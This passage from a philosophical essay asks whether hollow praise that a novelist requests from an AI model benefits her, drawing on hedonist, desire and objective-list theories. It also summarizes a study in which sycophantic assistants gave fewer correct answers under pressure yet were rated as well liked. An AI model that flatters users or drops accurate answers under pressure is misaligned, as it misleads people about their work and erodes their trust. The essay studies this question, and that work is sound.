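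Comparing praise with silence on the novelist's single evening favors the hedonist, because the praise adds some pleasant hours and takes nothing from her. People can therefore prefer it to silence without being hedonists. The theories begin to disagree when she has to give something up for the pleasure, such as notes that would have improved the chapter.

Weijers also doubts that people can imagine the businessman's life as the story describes it. So much deception would be hard to miss, and a faithless wife's hugs would probably lack some tenderness. Weijers proposes instead a story about Jenny, a committed atheist who loves discussing atheism with her husband, Fred. Fred secretly becomes religious. He keeps up the conversations for her sake, puts more effort into the marriage because of his new faith, and never gets caught. Jenny is happier than she would have been if Fred had never converted.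 Readers who think the deceived Jenny has the better life must accept that even serious deception can leave the person deceived better off. But the deception also comes with a better marriage, so someone who values good relationships for their own sake could prefer her life without being a hedonist.

Petersen suggests another change to the original story, in which the businessman doesn't want to know certain things about his life because knowing them would put his happiness at risk. Petersen guesses that more people would then accept that his life was going well. The novelist resembles him in that she has asked for no notes tonight, but she knows roughly what she is declining to hear.

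### A defense based on experience

*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble, 2016) starts from the idea that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it changes what her experience is like. Bramble argues that if success could benefit someone without affecting her experience, it could do so after her death. But Emily Dickinson and John Kennedy Toole became famous after they died, and we still think of their lives as unfortunate. Bramble concedes that this isn't decisive, because posthumous fame might benefit them, but only slightly.

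Bramble agrees with Nozick that plugging into the machine would not be best for a person, but for the hedonist's reason that the machine might be unable to produce the full pleasures of love and friendship. People who don't really love us get small things wrong, such as being too patient or missing a chance to amuse us, and over the years we lose some pleasure without noticing. If the same is true of an assistant, its company may give the novelist less pleasure in the long run than a friend's would, even if she can't tell the difference. This would be a reason not to replace her friends with the assistant, but not an objection to spending one pleasant evening with it.

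Bramble argues that a pleasure that feels no different from earlier ones adds nothing in itself to how well a life goes as a whole. It can still be useful, as a morning coffee that tastes the same as ever may relax or sustain us. On this view, the first "it's wonderful" may be good in itself for the novelist who asks for praise every night, but the two-hundredth, if it feels just the same, is good only for effects such as better sleep.

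This would explain, without appealing to truth or achievement, why a year of dictated compliments looks like a poor sort of life. But it is hard to believe that a familiar pleasure is worth nothing in itself while we enjoy it. If the same were true of pain, a hundredth identical headache would do no harm in itself, so a hedonist who accepts Bramble's claim has to explain why pain is different.

### What the novelist is pleased about

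So far "pleasure" has covered two things. Sensory pleasure is a pleasant feeling, like the warmth of a bath. Attitudinal pleasure is being pleased that something is the case, and it need not involve any particular sensation. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, describes someone who wants peace and quiet instead of pleasant sensations, gets it, and is pleased to have it. A hedonist who counts only sensations would have to say that this person is not very well off. Heathwood, like Fred Feldman, therefore treats attitudinal pleasure as basic. A massage or a mouthful of wine is a sensory pleasure because the person is pleased to be feeling it.

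Bramble rejects this approach, arguing that we want pleasant feelings because they are pleasant, not the other way round. But attitudinal pleasure is always about something, so we can ask whether that thing is true.

Feldman's book *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004) sets out a family of hedonist theories that make use of this. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *Pleasure and the Good Life*, explains, the older hedonists measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, and Feldman's variants add further factors. One of the factors is truth:

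value of a pleasure = intensity × duration × truth factor

In *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, Berkovski (2012) sets the last term, the truth factor, at 1 if what the person is pleased about is true and at a fraction well below 1 if it isn't. A hedonist can then say that the businessman's life was worse than it felt, since he was pleased about love and respect that did not exist.

Feldman doesn't think hedonists need the adjustment. According to the review, he thinks people who object to false pleasures are judging the life as observers, when they should be imagining it from the inside. Even without the adjustment, hedonists count any distress the truth causes the businessman, and if it causes him none, they have nothing to subtract.

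Berkovski shows that the discount depends on what the pleasure is about. Suppose someone enjoys what he thinks is cheesecake, but a cook has made it from chicken. If he is enjoying the taste, his pleasure should count in full, because he really is tasting it. If he is pleased to be eating cheesecake, his pleasure is false and loses most of its value. We can ask the same question about the novelist.

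She may be pleased that the chapter is wonderful. If it is weak, her pleasure is discounted. The discount depends on the chapter's quality, not on how the compliment came about, so if she has misjudged a superb chapter, the same hollow praise gives her pleasure in something true, and that pleasure counts in full.

Or she may be pleased that something is treating her kindly, which is true if she only means that she is getting warm, patient replies. She could also mean that somebody cares about her, but that is probably false, and she would probably deny believing it.

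She may also be pleased just that the words are being said, as someone enjoys hearing a favorite song. The words are on her screen, so her pleasure is not discounted for being about something false.

Her comfort may not be about anything. According to the review, psychologists think moods often have no object. If praise produces a warm feeling automatically, as the department-store experiments suggest, there may be nothing to apply a truth factor to.

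### Whether she can be pleased without believing

The novelist probably can't be pleased that the chapter is wonderful, because she wants it to be wonderful but doesn't believe it is. Heathwood argues that being pleased that something is so just is wanting it for its own sake and believing that it is so. Al Gore could delight for a time in having won an election he did not win, because he believed he had won it. The discount therefore can't apply to the novelist unless she half-believes the compliment. It can apply to the man with the general warning, who may well come away thinking that a weak chapter is good.

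In *Happiness, Pleasure and Belief*, Skidelsky argues that this way of talking confuses being pleased that something is so with taking pleasure in something. Someone who says "I'm pleased that I received only three strokes of the cane" is reporting a belief and a preference, but no pleasure. Taking pleasure in something requires experiencing it, but not believing anything about it. Someone can enjoy a fine wine without knowing which wine it is. People can also enjoy a thought without believing it. Skidelsky quotes Virginia Woolf, who sinks into a window seat with a good cigarette and feels that "We are all going to heaven". It would be silly to correct her, because she doesn't believe it.

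The novelist's pleasure may well be like Woolf's. As the imagination account in the previous section suggested, the novelist plays with the thought of a wonderful chapter and enjoys it. She really is having that thought, so on Berkovski's reasoning about the cheesecake her pleasure should count in full. If we also required the content of the thought to be true, we would have to discount the pleasure people take in daydreams and fiction, and hardly anyone thinks a reader's enjoyment of a novel is worth less to her because the events never happened.

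Some feelings also conflict with belief, like the fear of someone who knows that a high balcony is safe. The novelist would have a similar conflict if she felt as though her chapter were wonderful while judging that it isn't. A truth-adjusted hedonist would have the best case for discounting her pleasure here, though the novelist is still not deceived.

Petersen gives a reason to be wary of any such discount. A stranger points a gun at you, counts to ten and walks away, and you never learn that the gun was a toy. Petersen uses this case against Wayne Sumner's theory, which counts happiness toward well-being only if it is informed, but the case is also awkward for a truth factor. The danger wasn't real, but it would be odd to say your terror was only a quarter as bad for you as it felt. A hedonist who discounted false pleasures but not false fears would have to explain why truth matters only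 to pleasure.

### The evening in numbers

The comparison depends heavily on what follows the evening, as in this example with invented numbers. One unit is an hour of pleasure at intensity 1, and silence counts as zero. Hollow praise gives the novelist +4 for two hours, or 8 units. Candor gives her −3 for two hours, or −6, but leads her to revise the chapter, and the better chapter brings one unit a day for twenty days, for a total of 14. True encouragement gives her +3 for two hours, and she still makes the revision, so her total is 26.

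The table's truth factor of 0.25 applies only to the praise, on the assumption that she is pleased about something false. Her feelings about candor and true encouragement count in full because they are responses to real faults and strengths.

| What happens afterwards | Hollow praise | Hollow praise × 0.25 | Candor | True encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She revises after candor or encouragement, but not after praise | 8 | 2 | 14 | 26 |
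| She never revises | 8 | 2 | −6 | 6 |
| She revises whatever the reply | 28 | 22 | 14 | 26 |

If praise is the only reply that stops her revising, it is the worst of the three, with or without the truth factor. If she was never going to revise, praise is best for an ordinary hedonist. Adding the truth factor puts true encouragement ahead, by 6 to 2, but candor still comes last. The bottom row is closest to the original single evening, because she returns to the chapter with the same low opinion of it. In that row, praise narrowly wins without the truth factor and narrowly loses with it.

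Without the truth factor, candor beats praise only if it raises her chance of revising by more than 70 percentage points, since it has to make up 14 units out of a possible 20. With the truth factor, 40 points are enough. True encouragement needs to raise the chance by only 10 points to beat praise, even without the truth factor. So a hedonist can usually argue best against hollow praise by pointing to a true and kind reply that was available, rather than to candor.

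These sums hardly matter on the night before she decides about her job, because the praise could affect her decision. Suppose she would lose 1,000 units over the following years by resigning by mistake. If the praise made that mistake just one percentage point more likely, the expected loss would be 10 units, more than the 8 she gained. The coupon experiment suggests that flattery can sway a choice even when the recipient discounts it, so a hedonist has good reason to worry about praise on that night.

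The result is very different for a year of nightly praise. If every evening were worth 8 units, the year would be worth 2,920, and she would have to lose 146 revisions worth 20 units each before the habit did her net harm. Few people will believe this figure. She would probably get less from each compliment as the months passed, and on Bramble's view most of the repetitions would add nothing in themselves. The sum also leaves out any effect on her friendships or her ability to take criticism, which we would have to measure.

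### Whether truth-adjusted hedonism is still hedonism

G. E. Moore objected to John Stuart Mill that anyone who ranks some pleasures above others that are equally pleasant admits that something besides pleasure is good. Berkovski makes the same objection to the truth factor. Two women might read the same compliment, believe it, and feel exactly the same for two hours, though one has written a wonderful chapter and the other a weak one. The formula gives the first woman 8 units and the second 2. Since they felt the same amount of pleasure, the difference must come from whether the compliment is true.

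Feldman replies that his theories still count only pleasures and pains. Truth changes how much a pleasure is worth, but has no value on its own. Crisp's R, with her great novel but no enjoyment, would still score zero, whereas someone who thinks achievement is good in itself would give her a high score. So truth-adjusted hedonism does differ from a theory that puts truth on a list of goods.

The reviewer isn't satisfied, because hedonism's guiding idea was that a life gets better only by containing more pleasure or less pain. Feldman can try to save that idea by making the fact part of the pleasure, so that the two women don't have the same pleasure. Berkovski compares this to redefining "desk" to mean a desk together with the phone on it. We can talk that way, but the original desk is still there, and so is the feeling the two women share.

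Berkovski and the reviewer seem to be right. Anyone who thinks the second woman benefited less from her evening believes that truth matters to well-being, at least where there is some pleasure for it to affect, even if they call their view hedonism. A hedonist who doesn't want to concede this can follow Heathwood, who accepts that deceived people may be very well off and says that we look down on their lives because they do badly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement. Such a hedonist could agree with Eylon and Heyd that enjoying praise one sees through shows a lack of self-respect, and still hold that the novelist's evening was good for her.

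## What desire theories say: wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

The assistant can satisfy the novelist's wish to hear that her chapter is wonderful, but not her wish for it to be wonderful, so she gets praise without what Smith called praiseworthiness. On a desire-satisfaction theory, the unfulfilled wish matters in itself, whereas to a hedonist it matters only through its effect on her pleasures and pains.

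### Getting what she asked for

The simplest version of the theory counts every desire a person actually has. On this view, as Heathwood (2014) explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what we want is good for us in itself, and wanting something that doesn't come about is bad for us. Stronger desires count for more. A person benefits when the thing she wanted happens, even if she doesn't feel fulfilled.

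Suppose the novelist's wish for praise has a strength of 5 and her wish for a good chapter a strength of 9. If the chapter is weak, praise leaves her at 5 − 9 = −4, and silence leaves her at −5 − 9 = −14. By this measure she has a poor evening, but she is 10 points better off than if the assistant had said nothing. The chapter is equally weak either way, so the praise didn't cause her larger disappointment. (Subtracting points for frustrated desires is what Heathwood elsewhere calls the received approach. Without the subtraction, the praise is worth 5.)

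Why someone wants the praise also matters. Heathwood describes someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. If she cancels the trip and it snows anyway, the snow does her no good. Many desire theorists therefore hold that getting what we want benefits us only if we want it for its own sake. The man who has seen a general warning is in much the same position if he wants to hear "it's wonderful" as a sign that his chapter is good. He gets the words, but they aren't the sign he wanted. The novelist can't have wanted them as a sign, since she dictated them. She may want them as a means to a calmer evening, in which case the calm is what benefits her, or she may want to hear them for their own sake.

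### Her own life, and the whole of it

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, objects that the simple theory counts too many desires. He imagines meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. It is hard to believe that this makes Parfit's own life go better. What he calls the Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life.

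Both of the novelist's desires are about her own life, so the restriction doesn't exclude either. Parfit describes a parent in exile whose children's lives go badly because of how he raised them. He wanted to be a good parent, so on the Success Theory his own life has gone worse, even if he never finds out. Similarly, if the man with the warning comes away convinced that his weak chapter is good, he has failed at something he cares about, and he may also have wanted not to be misled about it. The novelist has also failed at something she cares about, but she hasn't been misled.

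Cases like the exile's lead Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, to reject desire theories. He holds that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience, at least indirectly. If the novelist's chapter is superb but she never learns this, then on the Success Theory she has what she most wanted. Yet it seems to have done her little good if she went to bed thinking she had failed. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, discusses the possible repair of ignoring desires whose satisfaction we are unaware of. An honest reader could then turn her unnoticed success into a benefit by telling her about it. Hollow praise can't do that, because she has no reason to believe it.

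Parfit also thinks it is a mistake to add up desires one by one. If we did, a year of nightly praise would give the novelist 365 satisfied desires, worth 1,825 points at a strength of 5 each, against perhaps a single frustrated wish that she hadn't become someone who needs the praise. In Parfit's own example, somebody injects you with an addictive drug and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. Each morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which you satisfy at once, and the dose itself is neither pleasant nor painful. Adding up satisfied desires implies that the person who addicted you did you a great favor.

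Parfit finds this unbelievable, so he prefers to count only global desires, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. On this view we should ask the novelist whether she would prefer a year with nightly praise or one without. Her answer already takes her nightly wishes into account, so they get no separate weight. She might be content with whichever year she had, in which case Parfit says we should compare how glad she would be of each. If she would be mildly glad of the year of praise and very glad of a year with fewer compliments and more finished chapters, the second year is better for her. Global desires are less help with a single evening, since few people's view of their life as a whole depends on one compliment.

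### Being drawn to something and merely choosing it

A preference about one's whole life may also express one's ideals rather than one's own good. The novelist might prefer a life of severe honesty because she admires it, even if it would make her miserable. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, thinks desire theorists can deal with both ideals and addictions by separating two senses of "want". In the first, people want whatever they are disposed to choose, while in the second they want only what genuinely appeals to them. Suppose you crave the last slice of pizza but give it to a friend because that seems selfless, and you go on craving it all evening. You did what you most wanted in the first sense, but not in the second. Heathwood argues that only the second sense is relevant to well-being, which explains why giving away the slice was a sacrifice even though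 you chose to do it.

The praise presumably appeals to the novelist tonight. Her wish to improve could be a want of either kind. Heathwood describes a smoker who quits and spends a month fighting constant cravings. He does what he chooses to do, but the month is bad for him because not smoking has no appeal. If the novelist revises her work without finding improvement appealing, honest notes will give her nothing she is drawn to at the time, whatever they lead to later. But many writers are excited by the thought of a good chapter, and for them the notes serve a desire that may be stronger than the wish for praise.

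The distinction matters even more for the year of nightly requests. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees, though he gets nothing out of it. By the two-hundredth night, the novelist may be typing her request in much the same way. If so, the praise has no value in itself on Heathwood's theory, which is close to what Bramble concluded about repeated pleasures. The assistant's records would show 365 requests whether she loved the praise or had stopped caring about it. Economists often prefer to define desires by choices because choices are easier to measure, but Heathwood says that doesn't make the definition right.

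If the praise still delights the novelist every night, Heathwood and Parfit disagree. Heathwood thinks that if Parfit's drug really appealed to the user and had no bad effects, supplying it would be like introducing someone to a new food or hobby. So he would count the praise as a benefit even if the novelist would rather not want it. This seems right for a habit that does no damage. But the year looks unattractive in large part because we suspect it would damage something, such as her friendships or her writing.

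### What fuller information would change

Philosophers often deal with bad desires by asking what the person would want if she knew more. On an informed-desire theory, what is good for us is what we would want if we knew and vividly appreciated all the facts, apart from any facts about what is good. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives the example of someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that she has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If she knew, she would probably stop wanting the pie. Likewise, the man with the warning would probably lose interest in this particular compliment if he learned that it was hollow.

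It changes the novelist's desire much less, because she already knows the fact that usually spoils a compliment. She may not know how good the chapter is or what the praise will lead to. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who discussed an early version of the theory, asked what a person would want if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". The emotional part matters because the novelist may know in the abstract that a habit of hearing praise could make criticism harder to take, without picturing herself next spring, putting down an editor's letter after the first paragraph.

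For the single evening, a forecast would show her back at her desk at the weekend with the same low opinion of the chapter, which gives her no reason to change her mind. For the night before she decides about her job, it would show whether the praise would lead her to resign. If so, she would probably put off her request until she had decided. For the year, she would have to picture all the evenings and their effects on her work and her friends. Whether she would still want them depends on those effects, which we can't discover by imagining them, however vividly.

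Full information can also change a person too much. A novelist who knew exactly how good her chapter was and how to fix it might need no comfort, and so might not want the praise. But her preference would be little guide to what is good for the actual novelist, who lacks that knowledge. The philosopher James Griffin made a similar point about caviar. He might love it if he were fully informed, but giving it to him before he has acquired the taste does him no good.

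The usual reply is to ask what her informed self would want for her as she is now. That self might well want her to have a kind word and an early night. But Heathwood notes that a perfectly informed self, acting as an advisor, might also feel contempt for someone so ignorant and wish them ill. We could stipulate that the advisor wants only what is good for her, but that would make the account circular, because what is good for her is what it is supposed to explain.

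Heathwood's own treatment of the pie is simpler. Eating it is good in itself for someone who badly wants it, but bad all things considered, because the allergic reaction will frustrate many of their other desires. Likewise, praise the night before the decision can be good in itself for the novelist but bad for her overall. This approach seems better because it gives sensible answers in every version of her case without requiring anyone to guess what a better-informed novelist would want, a guess that other people might be tempted to act on.

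### Tonight's wish and her other wishes

The novelist's wish for praise that evening doesn't conflict with her standing wish to improve, because she can have the praise now and the notes tomorrow. The two conflict only if the praise makes her less likely to do the work. With the strengths assumed earlier, getting the praise is worth 10 points more than not getting it, and a good chapter is worth 18 points more than a weak one. The praise therefore leaves her worse off only if it lowers her chance of fixing the chapter by more than about 56 percentage points. This calculation leaves out how long each desire lasts. Her wish for praise may be gone by morning, while she may want to write well for decades. Desire theorists disagree about whether duration matters. If it does, a much smaller drop would be enough to leave her worse off.

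A past resolution is harder to weigh. Suppose the novelist told the assistant in March always to be honest about her drafts, even if she begged it not to be, and tonight she begs. Heathwood considers someone who has wanted for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but strongly dislikes the idea when the day comes. Most people think it is better for him not to jump, however long he wanted to. If so, what the novelist wanted in March doesn't in itself count against praising her tonight. But Heathwood adds that if the man would spend years regretting that he didn't jump, perhaps he should have made himself do it. Similarly, if the novelist will be sorry at the weekend that she didn't get honest notes, that regret may count against the praise.

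The novelist may also wish she didn't want the praise. She might type, "I hate that I need this, but tell me it's wonderful." In a 1971 paper on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. When this man takes the drug, he can sensibly say that his craving moved him against his will. Some philosophers think that only second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, bear on well-being. On their view, the praise doesn't benefit a novelist who would rather not want it.

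Parfit gives a good reason not to dismiss unwanted desires altogether. Someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop, but he would prefer not to have this desire, because he would prefer not to be in pain. If unwanted desires didn't count, his pain couldn't be bad for him, which is absurd. The novelist may likewise wish she didn't want praise because she would rather not feel so wretched about the chapter. That is no reason not to comfort her. But if she thinks wanting flattery is beneath her, she is more like Frankfurt's addict, and the praise deprives her of something she cares about.

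### Happiness that is informed and autonomous

Sumner later developed his own theory, on which well-being is authentic happiness. As Hawkins explains in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, happiness here is a stable, positive attitude toward one's life. A happy person both judges that her life meets her standards and feels fulfilled by it. One compliment won't produce this, though a year of compliments might influence how the novelist sees her life. Her happiness is authentic if it is informed and the values behind it are autonomous, meaning truly her own.

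Happiness is informed if learning more wouldn't change the person's assessment of her life. The novelist passes this test with respect to the praise, because she already knows it is hollow. She is under no illusion, and Sumner is fairly tolerant even of comforting illusions that people choose for themselves. In his 1992 article he asks whether an evening of virtual reality would always be worse for us than whatever the real world had to offer, and replies that it "seems excessively puritanical to say so".

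The autonomy test is harder to apply, because it depends on where she got her taste for praise. Sumner favors an approach like that of the philosopher John Christman, who asks whether the person would have resisted acquiring a value if she had been paying attention while it formed. Suppose the novelist cared little for compliments until an assistant praised every draft she showed it, unasked, for six months, and now she misses the praise when it stops. If she would have objected had she noticed what was happening, the taste isn't her own, and happiness that rests on it doesn't count toward her well-being. But she may have grown up without praise, like some of the users Altman described, in which case the assistant has met a wish she already had.

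Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, defends the theory that counts our actual desires whatever their origin, including artificially aroused ones. He argues that supposedly defective desires either aren't defective or are defective in a way the theory can accept. People do acquire many worthwhile tastes from someone trying to sell them something. But if we simply add up satisfied desires, a company could keep making the novelist better off by creating wants and then satisfying them, as in Parfit's drug example. Heathwood later restricts the theory to desires that involve genuine attraction, which removes some of these cases but not those in which the company has taught her to love the praise.

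Christman's test has its own weakness. Hawkins points out that a person judges how she acquired a value using the other values she already has. She imagines a woman whose loving parents raise her to be subservient to men. The woman trusts them, so she wouldn't have resisted even if she had reflected on what they were teaching her. A user who has come to trust an assistant over several years might likewise look back on how it shaped her tastes and see nothing wrong. Her approval would then be weak evidence that those tastes are her own.

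Subservience of this kind is an example of an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what a person can get. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen observed that people with very hard lives often learn to "take pleasure in small mercies" and to want little more. A novelist with nobody to read her drafts might likewise come to want hollow praise because it is available, and stop wanting a reader. Offering her a good reader could show whether this had happened, if we then saw whether she still asked the assistant for compliments.

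If the novelist lost interest in the compliments, it wouldn't follow that they had been bad for her. Sen argues that we underestimate how deprived people are if we judge by how content they seem. He doesn't claim that they would be better off without the small mercies. An adaptive preference makes the novelist's satisfaction a poor guide to how well her life is going, but taking the praise away wouldn't give her a reader. The praise is harmful only if it keeps her from looking for one.

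The novelist's low opinion of her work may also be an adaptation. Hawkins discusses Celie, the heroine of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose husband has told her for years that she is stupid and ugly. Celie comes to believe him and greatly underestimates what she could do on her own. If people have treated the novelist similarly, her judgment that the chapter is weak may be unreliable, and praise she knows is hollow can't correct it.

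### What people ask for and what they rate highly

Under desire theories, it matters what people really want from an assistant, and the evidence on this is mixed. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed the answers of 1,500 people in 75 countries whom an earlier survey had asked to imagine telling an AI model how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 percent. Most of the other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter.

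Naveed and Fain, in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), contrasted this finding with the ratings people give after talking to an assistant. They made four assistants from OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, telling one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and giving the fourth no special instructions. They first measured how often each gave the right answer to factual questions after repeated pressure to change its answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, with one randomly chosen assistant and rated it on five-point scales. The last two columns of the table show how many points lower people rated the accuracy-first assistant than the one in that row, after statistical adjustment.

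| Assistant | Right answers under pressure | Accuracy-first rated lower on respect by | Accuracy-first rated lower on satisfaction by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

People also trusted the accuracy-first assistant about half a point less than the one with no special instructions. So the assistant that best resisted pressure to give false answers was the least liked, even though truthfulness is what people most often say they want.

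This doesn't show that people secretly want falsehoods, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of policy. Nobody in the study chose a false answer over a true one. The survey also had different participants. The accuracy-first assistant was told to push back directly, be brief and skip unnecessary praise, and its manner may have put people off more than its honesty did. They still rated their satisfaction with it 3.76 out of 5 on average. The two sycophantic assistants did no better than the one with no special instructions, which suggests that extra flattery adds little once an assistant is already fairly agreeable.

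A rating also isn't a direct measure of desire. Heathwood's smoker would give his month without cigarettes a low score, though he chose it every day. Someone who asks for truthfulness in a survey may be choosing it in the same way, without finding it appealing. The ratings are probably better evidence of what appealed to people in the conversation, but they don't show what those people want from their writing or their lives as a whole. In a separate test of writing, Naveed and Fain had 198 people each draft two short emails and revise them after feedback from one of the four assistants. The emails improved by an average of 0.34 points on a five-point scale with the accuracy-first assistant and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one. After adjustment, they found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts, though a short email leaves much less room for improvement than a novel.

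None of these people had asked for flattery, so we can learn little about the novelist from the study. The survey is a little more helpful, though its answers averaged only 40 words and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as whatever was on people's minds at the time. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. But people often distinguished between what an assistant should do by default and what it should do on request. The novelist could have said in the survey that she wanted a truthful assistant and still ask hers for hollow praise tonight without contradicting herself.

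## What objective-list theories say: knowledge, achievement and self-respect

On an objective-list theory, getting the praise she wants makes the novelist better off only if it gives her something on the list.

Philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker includes pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but leaves out the appreciation of beauty and living a morally good life. To test whether a good belongs, he imagines two lives that are as alike as possible except that one contains more of it, and asks which is better for the person living it. Self-respect isn't on his list, but critics of flattery care about it most, so we should consider it too.

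### One good at a time

The compliment doesn't change the novelist's low opinion of the chapter, but she doesn't learn why it is weak. Hooker thinks that knowing important facts about yourself benefits you more than knowing general truths about physics or biology, and that your own failings are more important to know than other people's. So honest notes would be worth having for their own sake, not only because they might lead to a better chapter.

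The man with the general warning may form a false belief about his talent. In *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, Rice argues that false beliefs don't directly make a life worse, although they can have bad effects or keep someone from a real good. If Rice is right, the man's loss is the knowledge he might otherwise have had.

For achievement, Hooker holds that long and difficult projects count for more than narrow and easy ones, so a good novel would count for a lot. One compliment doesn't affect a writer's progress toward that. A year of compliments could lead her to skip revising, or it could keep her writing when she would otherwise have given up. Hooker also points out that people sometimes sacrifice pleasure, friends and knowledge to an obsession with a goal. An evening away from the novel isn't automatically a loss, because achievement is only one of several goods on the list.

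The comfort itself is a gain on Hooker's list, because he argues that innocent pleasure benefits people even if its source is trivial or rests on a mistake. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, is less sure that pleasure as such belongs on the list, because objective goods give lasting satisfaction and pleasures generally don't. If the novelist's comfort has gone by morning, Reichlin would probably say it was useful at most.

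Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, describes a "balancing" view, on which the less of a good someone has had, the more a further amount of it is worth compared with other goods. This helps to explain why a year of hollow praise differs from an evening of it. A writer who has had months of criticism and little comfort may gain more from a pleasant evening than from more criticism. After two hundred nights of compliments and no criticism, she would gain far more from criticism, even if the compliments were still as pleasant as the first.

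### Enjoying what is good

Hooker counts each good separately. Other philosophers think that goods benefit us only, or mainly, when we enjoy or want them. One example is Parfit's view about enjoying worthwhile things, such as knowledge and mutual love. *Well-being as enjoying the good* (Kagan 2009) defends the related view that being well off consists in taking pleasure in objective goods. These are called hybrid theories because they seem to combine something subjective, such as enjoyment, with something objective, such as knowledge.

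The pleasure has to be pleasure in the good thing. Hurka imagines someone who enjoys a piece of chocolate while reading poetry she doesn't enjoy. She has a pleasure and a worthwhile activity at the same time, but the pleasure isn't in the activity. Suppose the novelist's weak chapter contains one fine scene. If true encouragement helps her see what is fine about it, she enjoys something good. If she basks in "it's wonderful" while the scene is open on her screen, she enjoys the praise rather than the scene.

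On Kagan's theory, hollow praise may do little for her even if it is true. As Hurka explains, Kagan wants the pleasure to be properly connected to the good, and plausibly this means the good must help cause the pleasure. Suppose the chapter is superb, and the compliment somehow convinces her of this without her rereading the chapter. The assistant would have typed the same words about a terrible chapter, so the chapter's quality did not help cause her pleasure. A truth-adjusted hedonist would count that pleasure in full, but Kagan could not count it as the kind of enjoyment of the good that his theory requires.

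Hybrid theories differ over whether enjoyment and objective goods have value on their own. On what Hurka calls a radical theory, neither has value without the other, so the novelist's comfort has no value. On a moderate theory, each has some value by itself and more in combination.

That doesn't make it a harm. Kagan argues in *An Introduction to Ill-Being* that it is far from obvious how to get from a theory of what is good for people to a theory of what is bad for them. If knowledge is good, the matching bad might be ignorance or false belief, or there might not be one. Rice thinks that false beliefs, failed projects and unhealthy relationships aren't bad in themselves. If a failed project isn't bad in itself, it is hard to see why a pleasure would be bad merely because it has no worthwhile object.

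A radical hybrid theorist should therefore say that praise and silence are equally good for the novelist on the single evening, since the comfort does not affect her well-being. But true encouragement could have given her pleasure in something good. Compared with that, the praise leaves her worse off and so harms her in the comparative sense, even though the comfort itself is not bad.

Hurka doubts that enjoyment and objective goods have so little value without each other. He imagines a Tiger Woods who cares about golf only as a way to make money but has plenty of other pleasures. It would be strange to say that this Woods's life is no better than if he had earned the same money counting blades of grass. Hurka also finds it plausible that pleasure is good in itself, since a few more chocolates seem to make a life at least slightly better. If so, the novelist's comfort would have value too,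 as much as an equal amount of pleasure from chocolate.

His account of fitting attitudes has stranger results. Aristotle was largely wrong about physics, but Hurka thinks the pleasure he took in what he supposed was knowledge was still significantly good, because knowledge deserves to please us. By the same reasoning, if the man with the warning believes his weak chapter is good and takes pleasure in having written something good, his pleasure has a value that the novelist's may lack. She gets less from her praise in this respect because she isn't fooled by it. (The man is still missing some important self-knowledge.)

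Painful attitudes can be fitting too. Hurka's examples include regret at having failed in an important project. The novelist's dissatisfaction with her chapter therefore has value even though it hurts, and praise that cured her of it would deprive her of something good. On the single evening, the praise only gives her a rest from this feeling, and she returns at the weekend as dissatisfied as before.

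### The argument that the comfort is bad in itself

Someone who thinks the comfort harms the novelist even on an evening when nothing depends on it has to show more than that it fails to benefit her. The best argument I can construct combines fitting pleasure with self-respect:

1. Pleasure in praise is fitting only if the praise expresses a real opinion of the thing praised.
2. The novelist knows that hers doesn't.
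3. Someone who enjoys praise anyway, knowing this, shows a lack of self-respect.
4. Showing a lack of self-respect is bad for a person in itself.
5. So the comfort is bad for her, whatever its effects.

Eylon and Heyd call an honest compliment "fittingly pleasurable", and they blame the flattered person for enjoying "praise she knows in her heart is wrongly motivated." By a lack of self-respect they mean a failure to live up to one's own standards, in this case the standards that make honest compliments worth having. They also say that someone who finds out he has fallen for a fraud feels stupid or angry, while someone who finds out he has fallen for flattery feels ashamed, as if he had been partly at fault. The novelist might well be ashamed enough to close her laptop if a friend walked in.

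Even so, Eylon and Heyd don't think the fault is grave. They call it a vice "of weakness, not of wickedness" and trace it to people's proper concern for what competent judges think of them. Being unable to accept a compliment is also a defect.

The argument's opening premise is true of ordinary compliments, but a pleasure can fail to be fitting without being bad. A malicious person who enjoys someone else's pain responds to it in the opposite of the right way, while someone who enjoys counting blades of grass merely enjoys something that isn't worthwhile. Parfit's list of things that might be bad for people includes sadistic pleasure and aesthetic pleasure in what is in fact ugly, but not pleasure in trivial things. The novelist would come close to his second example if she admired her weak chapter as beautiful, but she only enjoys some kind words, which is much more like counting grass.

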